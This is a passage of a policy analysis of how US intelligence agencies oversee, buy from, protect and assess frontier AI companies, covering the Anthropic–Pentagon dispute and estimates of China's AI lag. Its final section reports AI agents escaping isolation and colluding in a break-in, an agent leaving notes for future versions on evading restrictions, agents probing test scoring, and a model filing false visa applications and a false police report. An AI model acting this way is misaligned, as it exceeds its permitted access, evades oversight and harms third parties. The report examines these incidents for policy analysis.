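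| What an agency might want to do | Is the company's consent enough? |
|---|---|
| Test or monitor the company's own network | Largely, if staff know that the company monitors it |
| Read an engineer's personal email or search her home | No. Agents need her own consent or legal authority such as a court order |
| Read customers' conversations | Usually not, outside emergencies and threats to the service itself |
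| Have the CIA investigate staff | No. Congress ruled it out in 1947 |
| See classified evidence about an employee | No. The government decides who gets access |
| Pass warnings to a rival AI company | Only partly. The antitrust exemption depends on the 2015 law |

A company's consent matters most for the work the AI Security Center is most likely to do, such as attacking the company's network to find its weak points. The legal limits that still apply after a company consents mostly protect its staff and customers, who never signed anything and are the least able to find out whether an agency has kept to those limits.

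### Who checks the agencies

The House and Senate intelligence committees have the widest view. By law the agencies must keep them "fully and currently informed", and since 2024 their leaders have had the right to attend hearings of the surveillance court. The committees can ask about the AI partnerships, read the classified annex to the June memorandum and cut off funding, but they can't make the administration publish on time. *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) reported in September that officials were almost two weeks late in releasing an opinion by the court. The March order was still secret in early December.

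The court reportedly criticized agencies for using filters to pick out Americans' messages without recording this as a search, according to *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, an opinion piece in Homeland Security News Wire. If so, the official count of searches was too low, and the count of mistakes may be too. Officials now record and restrict the use of one such FBI tool, according to the Volokh Conspiracy.

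Inspectors general audit the agencies from within. The Justice Department's inspector general must check a sample of Section 702 targets every year, and the NSA's could review how the AI Security Center treats the companies it helps. Their independence has looked weaker since January 2025, when Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires.

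The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) should have five members and needs three for a quorum. In early 2025 Trump fired its Democrats, leaving one member, Beth Williams. In April 2026 the board published a staff report that found the FBI's searches 98.5 percent compliant and supported renewing Section 702. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology called it a "BethCLOB report" in Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). The staff had access to classified records that Laperruque didn't, so the report's figures deserve some weight, but the board had no second member to disagree with its conclusions.

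Two of the fired members are suing. Their lawyer argued before a federal appeals court in November that Congress meant the board to be independent of the president (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*). James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, writes that the outcome could affect other agencies too. Even a full board could review little of the NSA's work with AI companies, because Congress set it up to review measures against terrorism, and China's theft of model weights is not terrorism.

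The committees are therefore the only outside bodies with clear authority over the partnerships. Jim Himes, a Democrat, is in line to chair the House committee in January. He has been pressing his colleagues to renew Section 702 before then, because he expects the new Congress to change it.

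## Agencies as customers of the companies they help protect

The intelligence committees also authorize the agencies' spending, some of which goes to the AI companies the agencies offer to protect. An agency's interests as a customer can conflict with its role as a protector. Suppose a company has just finished its best model, and the NSA's security advisers find that the company's network couldn't keep out a foreign intelligence service. The advisers would want the company to keep the model on a few machines until it had fixed the network, even if that took six months. Analysts elsewhere in the NSA would want a copy on their classified network this week, and they would want to use it for whatever their work required. A company's ban on certain uses would get in the analysts' way but wouldn't matter to the advisers.

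Each new customer also gives thieves another way in. In April 2026, unauthorized users reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos model through a contractor, according to the OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026), an automated summary of press reports. An agency that relies on contractors to run a model creates the same risk.

### What the agencies buy

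The Pentagon's purchases are the best documented, partly because one of them led to a lawsuit. US intelligence and defense agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. That July it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI received agreements with the same maximum that summer. The companies may have received far less than these maximums.

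The intelligence agencies reveal less, since much of their budget is classified. The Associated Press reported in 2024 that thousands of analysts across the agencies were using Osiris, a chatbot the CIA built. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, runs part of Maven, a Pentagon program whose software picks out objects such as vehicles in those images. Neither example shows which frontier models the two agencies buy or what they pay. The NSA uses Mythos, and Anthropic gave national security customers some of its help with securing critical software for free, so even a published contract value might understate the relationship.

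Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, was speaking mainly as a customer in August 2026 when he said the agency wanted access to "all the models", according to Defense One. He also promised that people would always check that the NSA's use of the models was legal. A customer might want every model in order to compare them and avoid depending on one supplier, but this aim is awkward for an agency that also helps protect the companies, because some will have weak security and the NSA would have to tell them to slow down.

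### The supplier clauses of the June memorandum

Trump's memorandum of June 5, the same one that offers the companies security help, also sets out what the government expects as their customer. Four clauses in the White House text matter most:

- Section 2(a) tells the agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals without delay".
- Section 2(c) tells them to ensure that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade a system they depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.
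- Section 3(b) tells agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies.
- Section 4(a) gave the agencies 120 days to rewrite their purchasing procedures so that they can bring in new models quickly and from several vendors.

Section 2(c) has a good security reason behind it, because if a developer could switch off a model on a classified network, a hacker inside the developer's systems might be able to do it too. But under the clause, a developer that found a dangerous fault after delivery could only warn the agency and offer a replacement. It couldn't withdraw the model itself. Anthropic was already in this position with Claude Gov, which it could not access, alter or shut down once the Pentagon had a copy.

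Section 3(b) is less clear. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), reads it as ordering an end to contracts with AI companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products, but the text doesn't quite go that far. A company that only writes a limit into a contract has no technical power to prevent a use, and one refusal is hardly a repeated pattern. Still, a company's lawyers would have to plan for the stricter reading, because the agency heads decide which conduct counts.

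Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year, and they must report each one to two White House advisers within 30 days. Trump listed "threat intelligence sharing" among possible reasons for an exception, so he evidently foresaw that ending a company's contract could also end some security cooperation with it. A company can reduce that risk by keeping its security arrangements with the NSA out of its sales contracts.

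### Anthropic's two limits

Trump wrote those clauses three months after the government tried to drop Anthropic as a supplier. The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform, and asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic had already relaxed its usual terms for national security customers, who could use Claude for offensive hacking and for analysing foreign intelligence. It then agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions, but kept the bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans.

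Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the limits in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. He said that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI can do things that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Better models could make the reliability argument obsolete, but they would strengthen the legal argument about surveillance.

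The Pentagon objected to a supplier having any say over how it uses AI. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every AI contract. When he met Amodei on February 24, he called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. Michael later testified that Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of the limits. If that is accurate, the objection is serious, because an officer under attack can't wait for a company's permission.

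Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept and threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk if it refused. The Pentagon normally uses that label, which lets it exclude a supplier, for firms tied to foreign adversaries. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits, which would have treated the company as essential to national security. Amodei refused on February 26. The next afternoon Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company.

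That bar was a greater threat to Anthropic than losing the contract, because it could have cost the company every customer that also sells to the military. Hegseth had warned on February 24 that a refusal would cut Anthropic off from anyone affiliated with the Pentagon. The contract was capped at $200 million, which Anthropic could easily do without, since the market valued it at almost $2 trillion by the time it went public in November.

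On March 4, a day after Hegseth signed the formal determination, Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." His March 2 memo had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat that might alter or disable its model during a war.

### The exceptions for the NSA

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. On March 26 Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ruled for the company and temporarily blocked parts of the government's action. On April 8 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the appeals judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having a court manage how the military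 obtains AI during a war.

Between these two rulings, Anthropic announced Mythos, which changed what the government stood to lose. By mid-April the White House was negotiating with the company over federal agencies' access to the model, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was already using the preview version.

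In May, Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, approved an arrangement for the NSA to keep receiving Anthropic's models, the *New York Times* reported. She did so mostly because the intelligence agencies didn't have enough of Nvidia's newest chips to run current models from OpenAI and others, while Anthropic's Mythos could run on the older chips in their classified networks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*. The White House also approved $9 billion for classified data centers, according to The Next Web's *The US blacklisted Anthropic as a security threat*.

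The shortage put the NSA in a weak position as a customer. Trump's policy of buying from several vendors doesn't help an agency whose machines can run only one of the models it wants. The new data centers should let the agencies change suppliers more easily, which will make it harder for Anthropic to insist on its terms. Older chips also tend to provide less protection for a model's weights while it is running. RAND's scale requires that protection from SL4 up, though a classified network's isolation makes up for some of what the older chips lack.

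Then in June parts of the agency lost access to the newer Mythos 5, after the export-control order, which cited national security, forced Anthropic to pull back its most advanced models. Some analysts learned on a Friday that they would lose access, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. The NSA's red teams reportedly lost Mythos too, because their access came through Project Glasswing. One source said the agency might still have access to earlier versions under older agreements. The administration later lifted the restrictions.

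The June 5 memorandum was meant to stop a supplier from cutting off an agency in this way, but the interruption came from the White House.

### Two courts, two laws

On August 27 Lin entered final judgment for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and denied it a hearing first. By then government lawyers had dropped the theory that Anthropic could reach into a deployed model, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI. Their remaining argument was that the Pentagon couldn't trust a company that had grown hostile in the press. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose any supplier it likes, but not that it may ban a critic from doing business with its contractors.

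On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority decided that the Pentagon didn't need to show bad intent because the law before the court covers "any person", whereas the law in Lin's case defines a supply-chain risk as something an "adversary" might do (Holland & Knight, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, Mondaq, 2026). The judges agreed that the Pentagon had skipped required steps, such as giving notice, but thought this had made no difference.

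The evidence was fairly thin. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency and on Anthropic's alleged complaint that a military operation would break its terms. The researchers worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and were using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic fixed the problem. Lin gave a milder account of the alleged complaint. She wrote that an unnamed executive had made a comment to a software vendor, that the record didn't show what had worried the executive, and that Amodei had told the Pentagon the company had no objection.

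The majority's stronger argument, which doesn't depend on either incident, is that Anthropic's training could lead Claude to refuse an order when lives depend on it. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao at the hearing in May: "This is a fundamental black box." The worry is reasonable for a military, but it applies to every frontier model. It also gives developers a reason to train refusals out of the versions they sell to the government, though people concerned about AI safety usually want a model to refuse some orders, even from a customer with authority.

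On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, warning in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

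For now, Lin's order blocks one designation and the other stands, so Pentagon contracting officers can still tell contractors to remove Claude. On November 20, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk and that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that the company's terms rule out weapons development and battlefield management. The restrictions he described are much broader than the two limits in the court record, and he may have been referring to the terms from before Anthropic offered to relax them.

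### Does dependence make a customer careful?

There is a good argument that an agency's roles as customer and protector support each other. An agency that relies on a model daily suffers immediately if someone tampers with it or it starts producing false information. The agency can test the model before buying it and hire people who know what to look for. A regulator has less at stake and usually sees less of the model.

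Some evidence suggests that defense and intelligence agencies vet AI companies and their models more thoroughly than most private customers do. The Pentagon spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before clearing it for top secret work. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers also tested each new Claude model before anyone could use it in operations, and Anthropic did not run or supervise the tests. Trump's memorandum requires the models that agencies adopt to be reliable, steerable and controllable, and directs the NSA and others to produce standard tests.

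But the customer cares most about its own copy. If Chinese hackers stole a model's weights from the developer's servers, the NSA's copy would still work just as well. The vetting and the tests protect the agency from a bad product but do little to prevent theft. A spy agency does have a reason to care about theft that a hospital or a bank doesn't, because a stolen Mythos would give its opponents the same tool for finding flaws. That gives the NSA a reason to want better security at Anthropic, but the reason comes from its rivalry with China and would exist even if the NSA had never bought anything.

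"Reliable" was also ambiguous, since Anthropic used it to mean that Claude wouldn't kill the wrong person and Michael used it to mean that Claude wouldn't refuse. Hegseth's insistence on "all lawful uses" doesn't prove that he would have put an unready model in charge of a weapon, since he could have bought the right to do so and never used it. The update to the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, which Trump ordered within 90 days of June 5, would be better evidence. If it required commanders to prove a model's reliability before relying on it, that would suggest that the department had taken the warning seriously and objected only to the warning coming from a supplier.

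The NSA's exceptions are harder to interpret. If officials believed that Anthropic might sabotage its models, Wiles put the need for a good product ahead of a security fear on some of the country's most sensitive networks. If they didn't believe it, the designation was meant to punish a supplier, which is roughly what Lin concluded. A kinder explanation is that a refusal matters less when the NSA is looking for software flaws than when a soldier is under fire. That would justify an exception for the NSA, but it doesn't explain why Hegseth barred contractors from using Claude for non-military work.

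Critics of a partnership fear that a company which depends on the agencies for protection can't refuse them anything else. Anthropic did refuse. On September 8, five days after Michael publicly confirmed that the designation stood (Washington Examiner, 2026, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*), the NSA joined in accusing Chinese companies of distilling Claude. The agency was still defending Anthropic's models in public while its parent department was trying to get rid of them. This is some evidence against the critics, though a public advisory takes little effort and covers every American developer at once. Private help would be a better test. Anthropic could compare the warnings it received from the NSA before and after February 27, and the intelligence committees could compare those warnings with the ones Google and OpenAI received.

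On use restrictions, the government's interest as a customer has clearly outweighed its interest in protecting AI companies, since officials were willing to hurt one of the country's leading developers over two limits on use. On security the record is mixed, because the White House did interrupt the NSA's own work in June on national security grounds. The new purchasing procedures, due on October 3, could help show which interest prevails. If they require a supplier to protect its weights to a stated level, such as SL3, before an agency can buy, then the agencies are using their money to make the companies safer. If they only shorten the time it takes to get a new model, the interest in buying has prevailed on security too. A case in which the AI Security Center advised the NSA to wait for a model until its developer fixed its security, and the NSA waited, would be even stronger evidence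 that the agencies put protection first.

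## Judging what foreign AI programmes can do

An official who wants a new model on the NSA's network before its developer has fixed its security can always argue that China is close behind. Intelligence agencies are responsible for finding out how close, and Trump's June memorandum told the Director of National Intelligence to give foreign AI priority. People who worry about misaligned AI also need to know, because a company can pause for safety work only as long as its lead lasts.

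### What an assessment would draw on

In an intelligence assessment, analysts combine different kinds of evidence into a judgement and say how confident they are in it. For a foreign AI programme, the easiest evidence to get is the models themselves. Most Chinese labs release their models' code and weights, according to *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper published by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission. A university can test the released models as well as the NSA can. But a developer may finish a model months before releasing it, or never release it.

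Chips are the next best guide, since training a stronger model generally takes more of them. Company accounts and customs records reveal a good deal about who has them. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.AI) combined. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips into China through Malaysia.

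The totals are less certain. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. *China’s AI runs on American chips*, published by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, puts the ratio at about sixteen to one. The two figures may measure different things, such as chips located in a country and chips that its companies control.

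A data center's power supply gives a rough idea of how many chips it can run. Suppose satellite photographs show enough transformers and cooling equipment for 100 megawatts. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, the site could run about 70,000. The photographs don't show whether the building is full, or whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers.

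The agencies can add intercepted messages and human sources. An intercept might reveal that a company is keeping a stronger model to itself, or that several companies have pooled their chips on government orders. An engineer recruited by the CIA might know how an unreleased model scored, or how Chinese officials would react if American companies slowed down. These sources have weaknesses too. For example, an executive who wants money from Beijing may exaggerate in messages that the NSA intercepts.

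Intelligence agencies need to know what American AI labs can do in order to compare foreign programmes with them. Public tests mostly compare released models, so they may miss models like Mythos, which Anthropic withheld from general release. An analyst who knew everything about Moonshot but nothing about OpenAI's unreleased work couldn't say how far apart the two companies were.

### What open testing shows

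Researchers usually measure how far Chinese AI trails by finding the American model that a new Chinese model roughly equals, then counting the months since the American one came out. CAISI (2026), the Commerce Department's testing center, ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields, including hacking and mathematics. It judged the model about as good as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. On tests DeepSeek chose itself, the model had performed about as well as models only two months old.

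CAISI uses a method borrowed from school exams to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty at the same time. On the resulting scale, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek 800. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds are about fourteen times DeepSeek's. On a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

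The measured gap between DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 depends heavily on the test. On one set of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek solved 97% and GPT-5.5 solved 100%. On PortBench, where a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 78%. CAISI wrote PortBench and keeps it private, so DeepSeek could hardly have trained on it, but outsiders can't check it.

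Percentage gaps can therefore mislead, because a test that is too easy to separate the best models can make a gap of many months look like a few points. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford's AI Index had the best American and Chinese models only 2.7% apart. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported that Bloomberg Intelligence found a 3% gap on a different benchmark in October.

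Some people distrust CAISI's assessments. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says that the center probably has a political agenda, and that its finding of a widening gap conflicts with an independent index that shows the gap holding steady. CAISI partly addressed this concern by committing to its tests before it had the results.

The British government's AI Security Institute measured only hacking ability. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Z.AI's GLM-5.2, four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. According to Import AI (2026), a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, GLM-5.2 had the shortest lag, on 70 narrow tests, and the gap grows on long simulated attacks. The institute placed DeepSeek's model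 between GPT-5 and a Claude model from November 2025, so the British and American testers nearly agree about it.

On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. Epoch AI's separate four-month figure compares open-weight models from any country with closed ones. 80,000 Hours puts the lag at six and a half months for late 2026. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, thinks it could grow to nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

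Open testing can quickly correct an alarm, as it did with Moonshot's Kimi K3. The day after the model's release in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the best American models at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). Within a week, the British and American testers, UK AISI and CAISI, had tried it on hacking. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. It never took full control of the Chrome software used in the tests, while the American models did so in about half of the 41 tasks. By September it had fallen from third to ninth in one overall ranking, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes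 technology gap with US* (2026).

The testers found that K3 completed the whole network attack on its own in one attempt out of ten, and that its safeguards didn't stop it from trying.

### Room to slow down, or a reason to race

A sound estimate of how far China is behind could help people who want to slow AI development. A six-month pause would look acceptable if the DNI could show that China was eight months behind, but not if it was four months behind. Public estimates of the gap differ by about that much. An agency that watched Chinese developers closely could also warn if they were catching up during the pause.

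The estimates could also be too alarming and cause people to race. Analysts are more likely to face an inquiry for missing a threat than for overstating one, and because the evidence is secret, outsiders can't easily correct an overstatement. If American companies then speed up, Chinese officials will notice and push their own companies harder, which could make the estimate come true.

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, cited a gap of six to nine months between American and Chinese AI to argue that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours. In July he took Kimi K3 as proof that the country couldn't risk slowing AI down with excessive regulation, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. 80,000 Hours starts from nearly the same estimate but argues that Chinese companies keep up only with American help, chiefly chips, so fear of China is a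 weaker reason not to slow down than it seems.

The two sides disagree less about the lag than about how fast Chinese companies would move without American chips and models to learn from. If the companies depend heavily on distillation, as the agencies claimed in their September advisory, they would probably slow down when the Americans did. No benchmark can measure this, but intelligence about what the companies can do by themselves might, and it would be more useful to the debate about pausing than another estimate of the lag in months.

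### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to the United States. American analysts had no reliable way to count the missiles that followed. In August 1958 the agencies jointly estimated that the Soviets would probably have their first 10 intercontinental missiles ready during 1959, and could have 100 a year after that and 500 within two or at most three years. The analysts based the larger numbers on what Soviet factories could build, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the high estimates by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages.

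By August 1960 the agencies disagreed so much that their joint estimate gave three figures for mid-1961: about 200 from the Air Force, 150 from the CIA, and 50 from the Army and Navy. That same month the first successful Corona spy satellite returned film covering more Soviet territory than all earlier U-2 spy plane flights combined. In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Historians now put the true number at about four.

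Politicians made claims about Soviet missiles before the photographs were available. Senator Stuart Symington, a former Air Force secretary, predicted 3,000 Soviet missiles within a few years, and John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on the claim of a missile gap. President Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed, partly because of the U-2 photographs, but he wouldn't reveal them. After Kennedy won, his defense secretary told reporters in February 1961 that there was no gap, and the White House disowned the remark. Kennedy still asked Congress that spring to speed up missile production, and the country eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

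The United States also used the better estimate politically. In October 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Pentagon's second-ranking official announced in a speech that the country was far ahead of the Soviet Union. Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba the following year, and some historians think he did so partly because the speech had publicly humiliated him. An accurate estimate showing a long lead therefore doesn't always lead to restraint, because the country that is ahead may use it to press its advantage.

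The missile gap episode mostly supports the fear of inflated estimates. The analysts' main mistake was to treat what a rival could build as what it would build. That mistake is easy to repeat with AI, for example by adding up China's chips and assuming that one company would use them all to train one model. The Air Force, which gave the highest figure in 1960, also stood to gain the most from new missiles. But secrecy did much of the damage, because Eisenhower couldn't publicly use his evidence against the gap.

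### Verifying an arms treaty

The same satellites later made it possible to limit missiles. President Johnson said in 1967 that their photographs had shown American guesses to be far off, and that the country had been building things it didn't need. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed one agreement in Moscow that restricted missile defenses and another that froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years.

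Neither side let inspectors in. Each relied on its own satellites and other technical means, and promised not to interfere with the other side's or hide weapons from them. Missile silos are large, slow to build and visible from above, so large-scale cheating would have been hard to hide. In 1983 American satellites detected a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty on missile defense didn't allow one. The Soviet government said for years that the radar was for tracking objects in space, but admitted in 1989 that it broke the treaty.

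Spy agencies made this restraint possible, and no civilian body could have done the job at the time. But their help was limited, because satellites could count silos but not the warheads inside the missiles. The freeze didn't cover warheads, and both countries went on to put several on each missile.

Like a missile silo, a large data center is hard to hide, and its power supply limits what it can do. The models inside are harder to observe, like warheads. Satellites might help verify an agreement to limit the size of data centers, but they couldn't show whether a developer had tested a model for misalignment before building a stronger one. Checking that would require inspectors, or chips that could report what they were computing.

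### Joint assessments under strain

The 1960 estimate's one virtue was that it gave all three figures, including the low one that came nearest the truth. The National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts at the ODNI, exists to produce such papers from the views of the 18 intelligence agencies, but it has been in trouble since 2025.

In May 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, Clayton's predecessor as DNI, removed the two CIA officers who led the council. O'Neill (2025), a retired CIA executive, writes in the opinion column *Israel-Iran war exposes danger of Trump valuing loyalty over intelligence* that this followed a judgement on Venezuela that contradicted the White House. In *Intelligence feud erupts between CIA, ODNI*, a Reuters report published by Daily Sabah, an intelligence official said instead that the two had created a toxic workplace and politicized intelligence, but offered no evidence.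 In August Gabbard stripped 37 current and former officials of their clearances, exposing a CIA officer who was working undercover abroad.

The CIA, which had been the main author of the council's assessments, stopped co-authoring them in 2025. A second Reuters report, published in The Straits Times as *‘Little lily pads’: US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* (2026), found that the council then produced assessments more slowly and that none had focused on the war in Iran. Two former officials and a current one said some analysts now avoid contradicting the White House for fear of retaliation, but didn't say on which subjects. The CIA says it "participates fully" in the council's work, and an ODNI official said the council's output was close to its historical level.

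There are signs of repair under Clayton. One official told Reuters that he recognises the council's value. Drudge Retort's (2026) partial reprint of the report cites another official as saying the CIA had begun to co-author some assessments again.

Neither Reuters report mentions AI, so any damage to assessments of Chinese AI is a guess. An analyst who is afraid to contradict the president on Iran would probably be careful about AI as well. The pressure could push estimates of the US lead over China in either direction, because a short lead helps a White House argue against regulation and a long one helps it claim credit for its export controls.

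Clayton's second job, as head of the Super Intelligence Force, makes this harder. If the council concluded that American companies could safely slow down for six months, its paper would go to Clayton, who is also responsible for keeping the country ahead. There's no public evidence that he has tried to influence any estimate. He could reduce suspicion of bias by publishing the council's estimate of China's lag, with the range and any dissents. Outsiders could then check it against the next Chinese model, probably within months, whereas Eisenhower's critics had to wait four years for satellite evidence.

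## Secrecy, foreign threats and the problem of misaligned AI

Outsiders can check estimates of how far China lags in AI each time a Chinese company releases a model. They have more trouble checking whether an American model will do what its developers intend, and a model can fail to do so even when no foreign government is involved.

The claim that intelligence agencies are poor partners on misalignment has three premises. The first is that they look for foreign adversaries, and misalignment doesn't involve one. The second is that they classify what they learn, so other researchers can't check it, repeat it or build on it. The third is that Trump has told them to help win the AI race, which gives them a reason to discount warnings that would slow the country down. The misbehaviour of American AI agents in 2026 and the government's response to it make it possible to test all three.

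### AI agents outside their limits

The July break-in at Hugging Face was the most serious case. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably done it. One agent had left notes on how future versions of itself could escape its internal restrictions, according to a Reuters report cited in Khaleej Times' *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet Trump officials about AI safety testing* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published its investigation on August 26. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

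Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Its agents also caused problems without any hacking. They submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a public form on the State Department's website, one in May and the rest in August. A department official said that nobody had processed the applications and that the website's systems were intact, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. Claude also sent Philadelphia police a false report of a homicide.

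In the summer, most of the visible response came from outside the intelligence agencies. Fifteen Republican state attorneys general asked OpenAI to keep its documents on the attack and suggested it might have broken consumer protection laws. The House cybersecurity committee asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for a briefing. The administration said little beyond confirming officials were monitoring the matter, according to Reuters' *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet with Trump advisers* (2026). Reuters mentioned no role for the NSA or the FBI, though they may have had one.

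By October Clayton was running the Super Intelligence Force and dealt with the visa applications himself. MeriTalk reported him as saying that he had immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organisations, patch their systems and prevent a repeat. He also demanded full openness with the public, according to the Polish broadcaster RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*.

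Clayton once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices the financial markets, and he handled the AI failure as a matter of disclosure and liability, much as a regulator would handle a faulty product. So the country's top intelligence official can take an AI failure seriously even when no foreign power is behind it. But he was acting as head of a White House task force, so his response is weak evidence of what staff at the NSA or the ODNI would do.

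### Problems without an adversary

The NSA explains its AI Security Center almost entirely in terms of adversaries. NSA officials write that adversaries are testing tools against American AI and that the center must stay ahead of them through intelligence-driven collaboration. For the NSA, intelligence means intercepted messages and knowledge of foreign hackers' habits. Neither would have predicted the Hugging Face attack, because no foreign service had planned it. A break-in by an AI agent can look like one by a person, though, so once the attack had begun, the NSA could have used its files on foreign hackers to help rule them out.

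The tests that Trump ordered on June 2 have a similar limit, because they measure only how well a model can hack. Suppose two models each complete 80% of the NSA's hacking tasks, but one always stays within its assigned target and the other strays into someone else's network in one run out of twenty. They would get the same score, although the second is far more dangerous to leave unattended. A model that files false visa applications might not reach the threshold, because filling in a web form takes no hacking skill.

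The threshold is still relevant to misalignment, because a misaligned model can do more damage the better it hacks. The NSA's test would therefore pick out many of the models that most need checking for misalignment. The definition in the unpublished framework may also be wider than the one in the order. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports, citing sources, that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and that neither phrase is clearly defined. Officials could read "national security risks" to include a tendency to deceive, but nobody has reported that they do.

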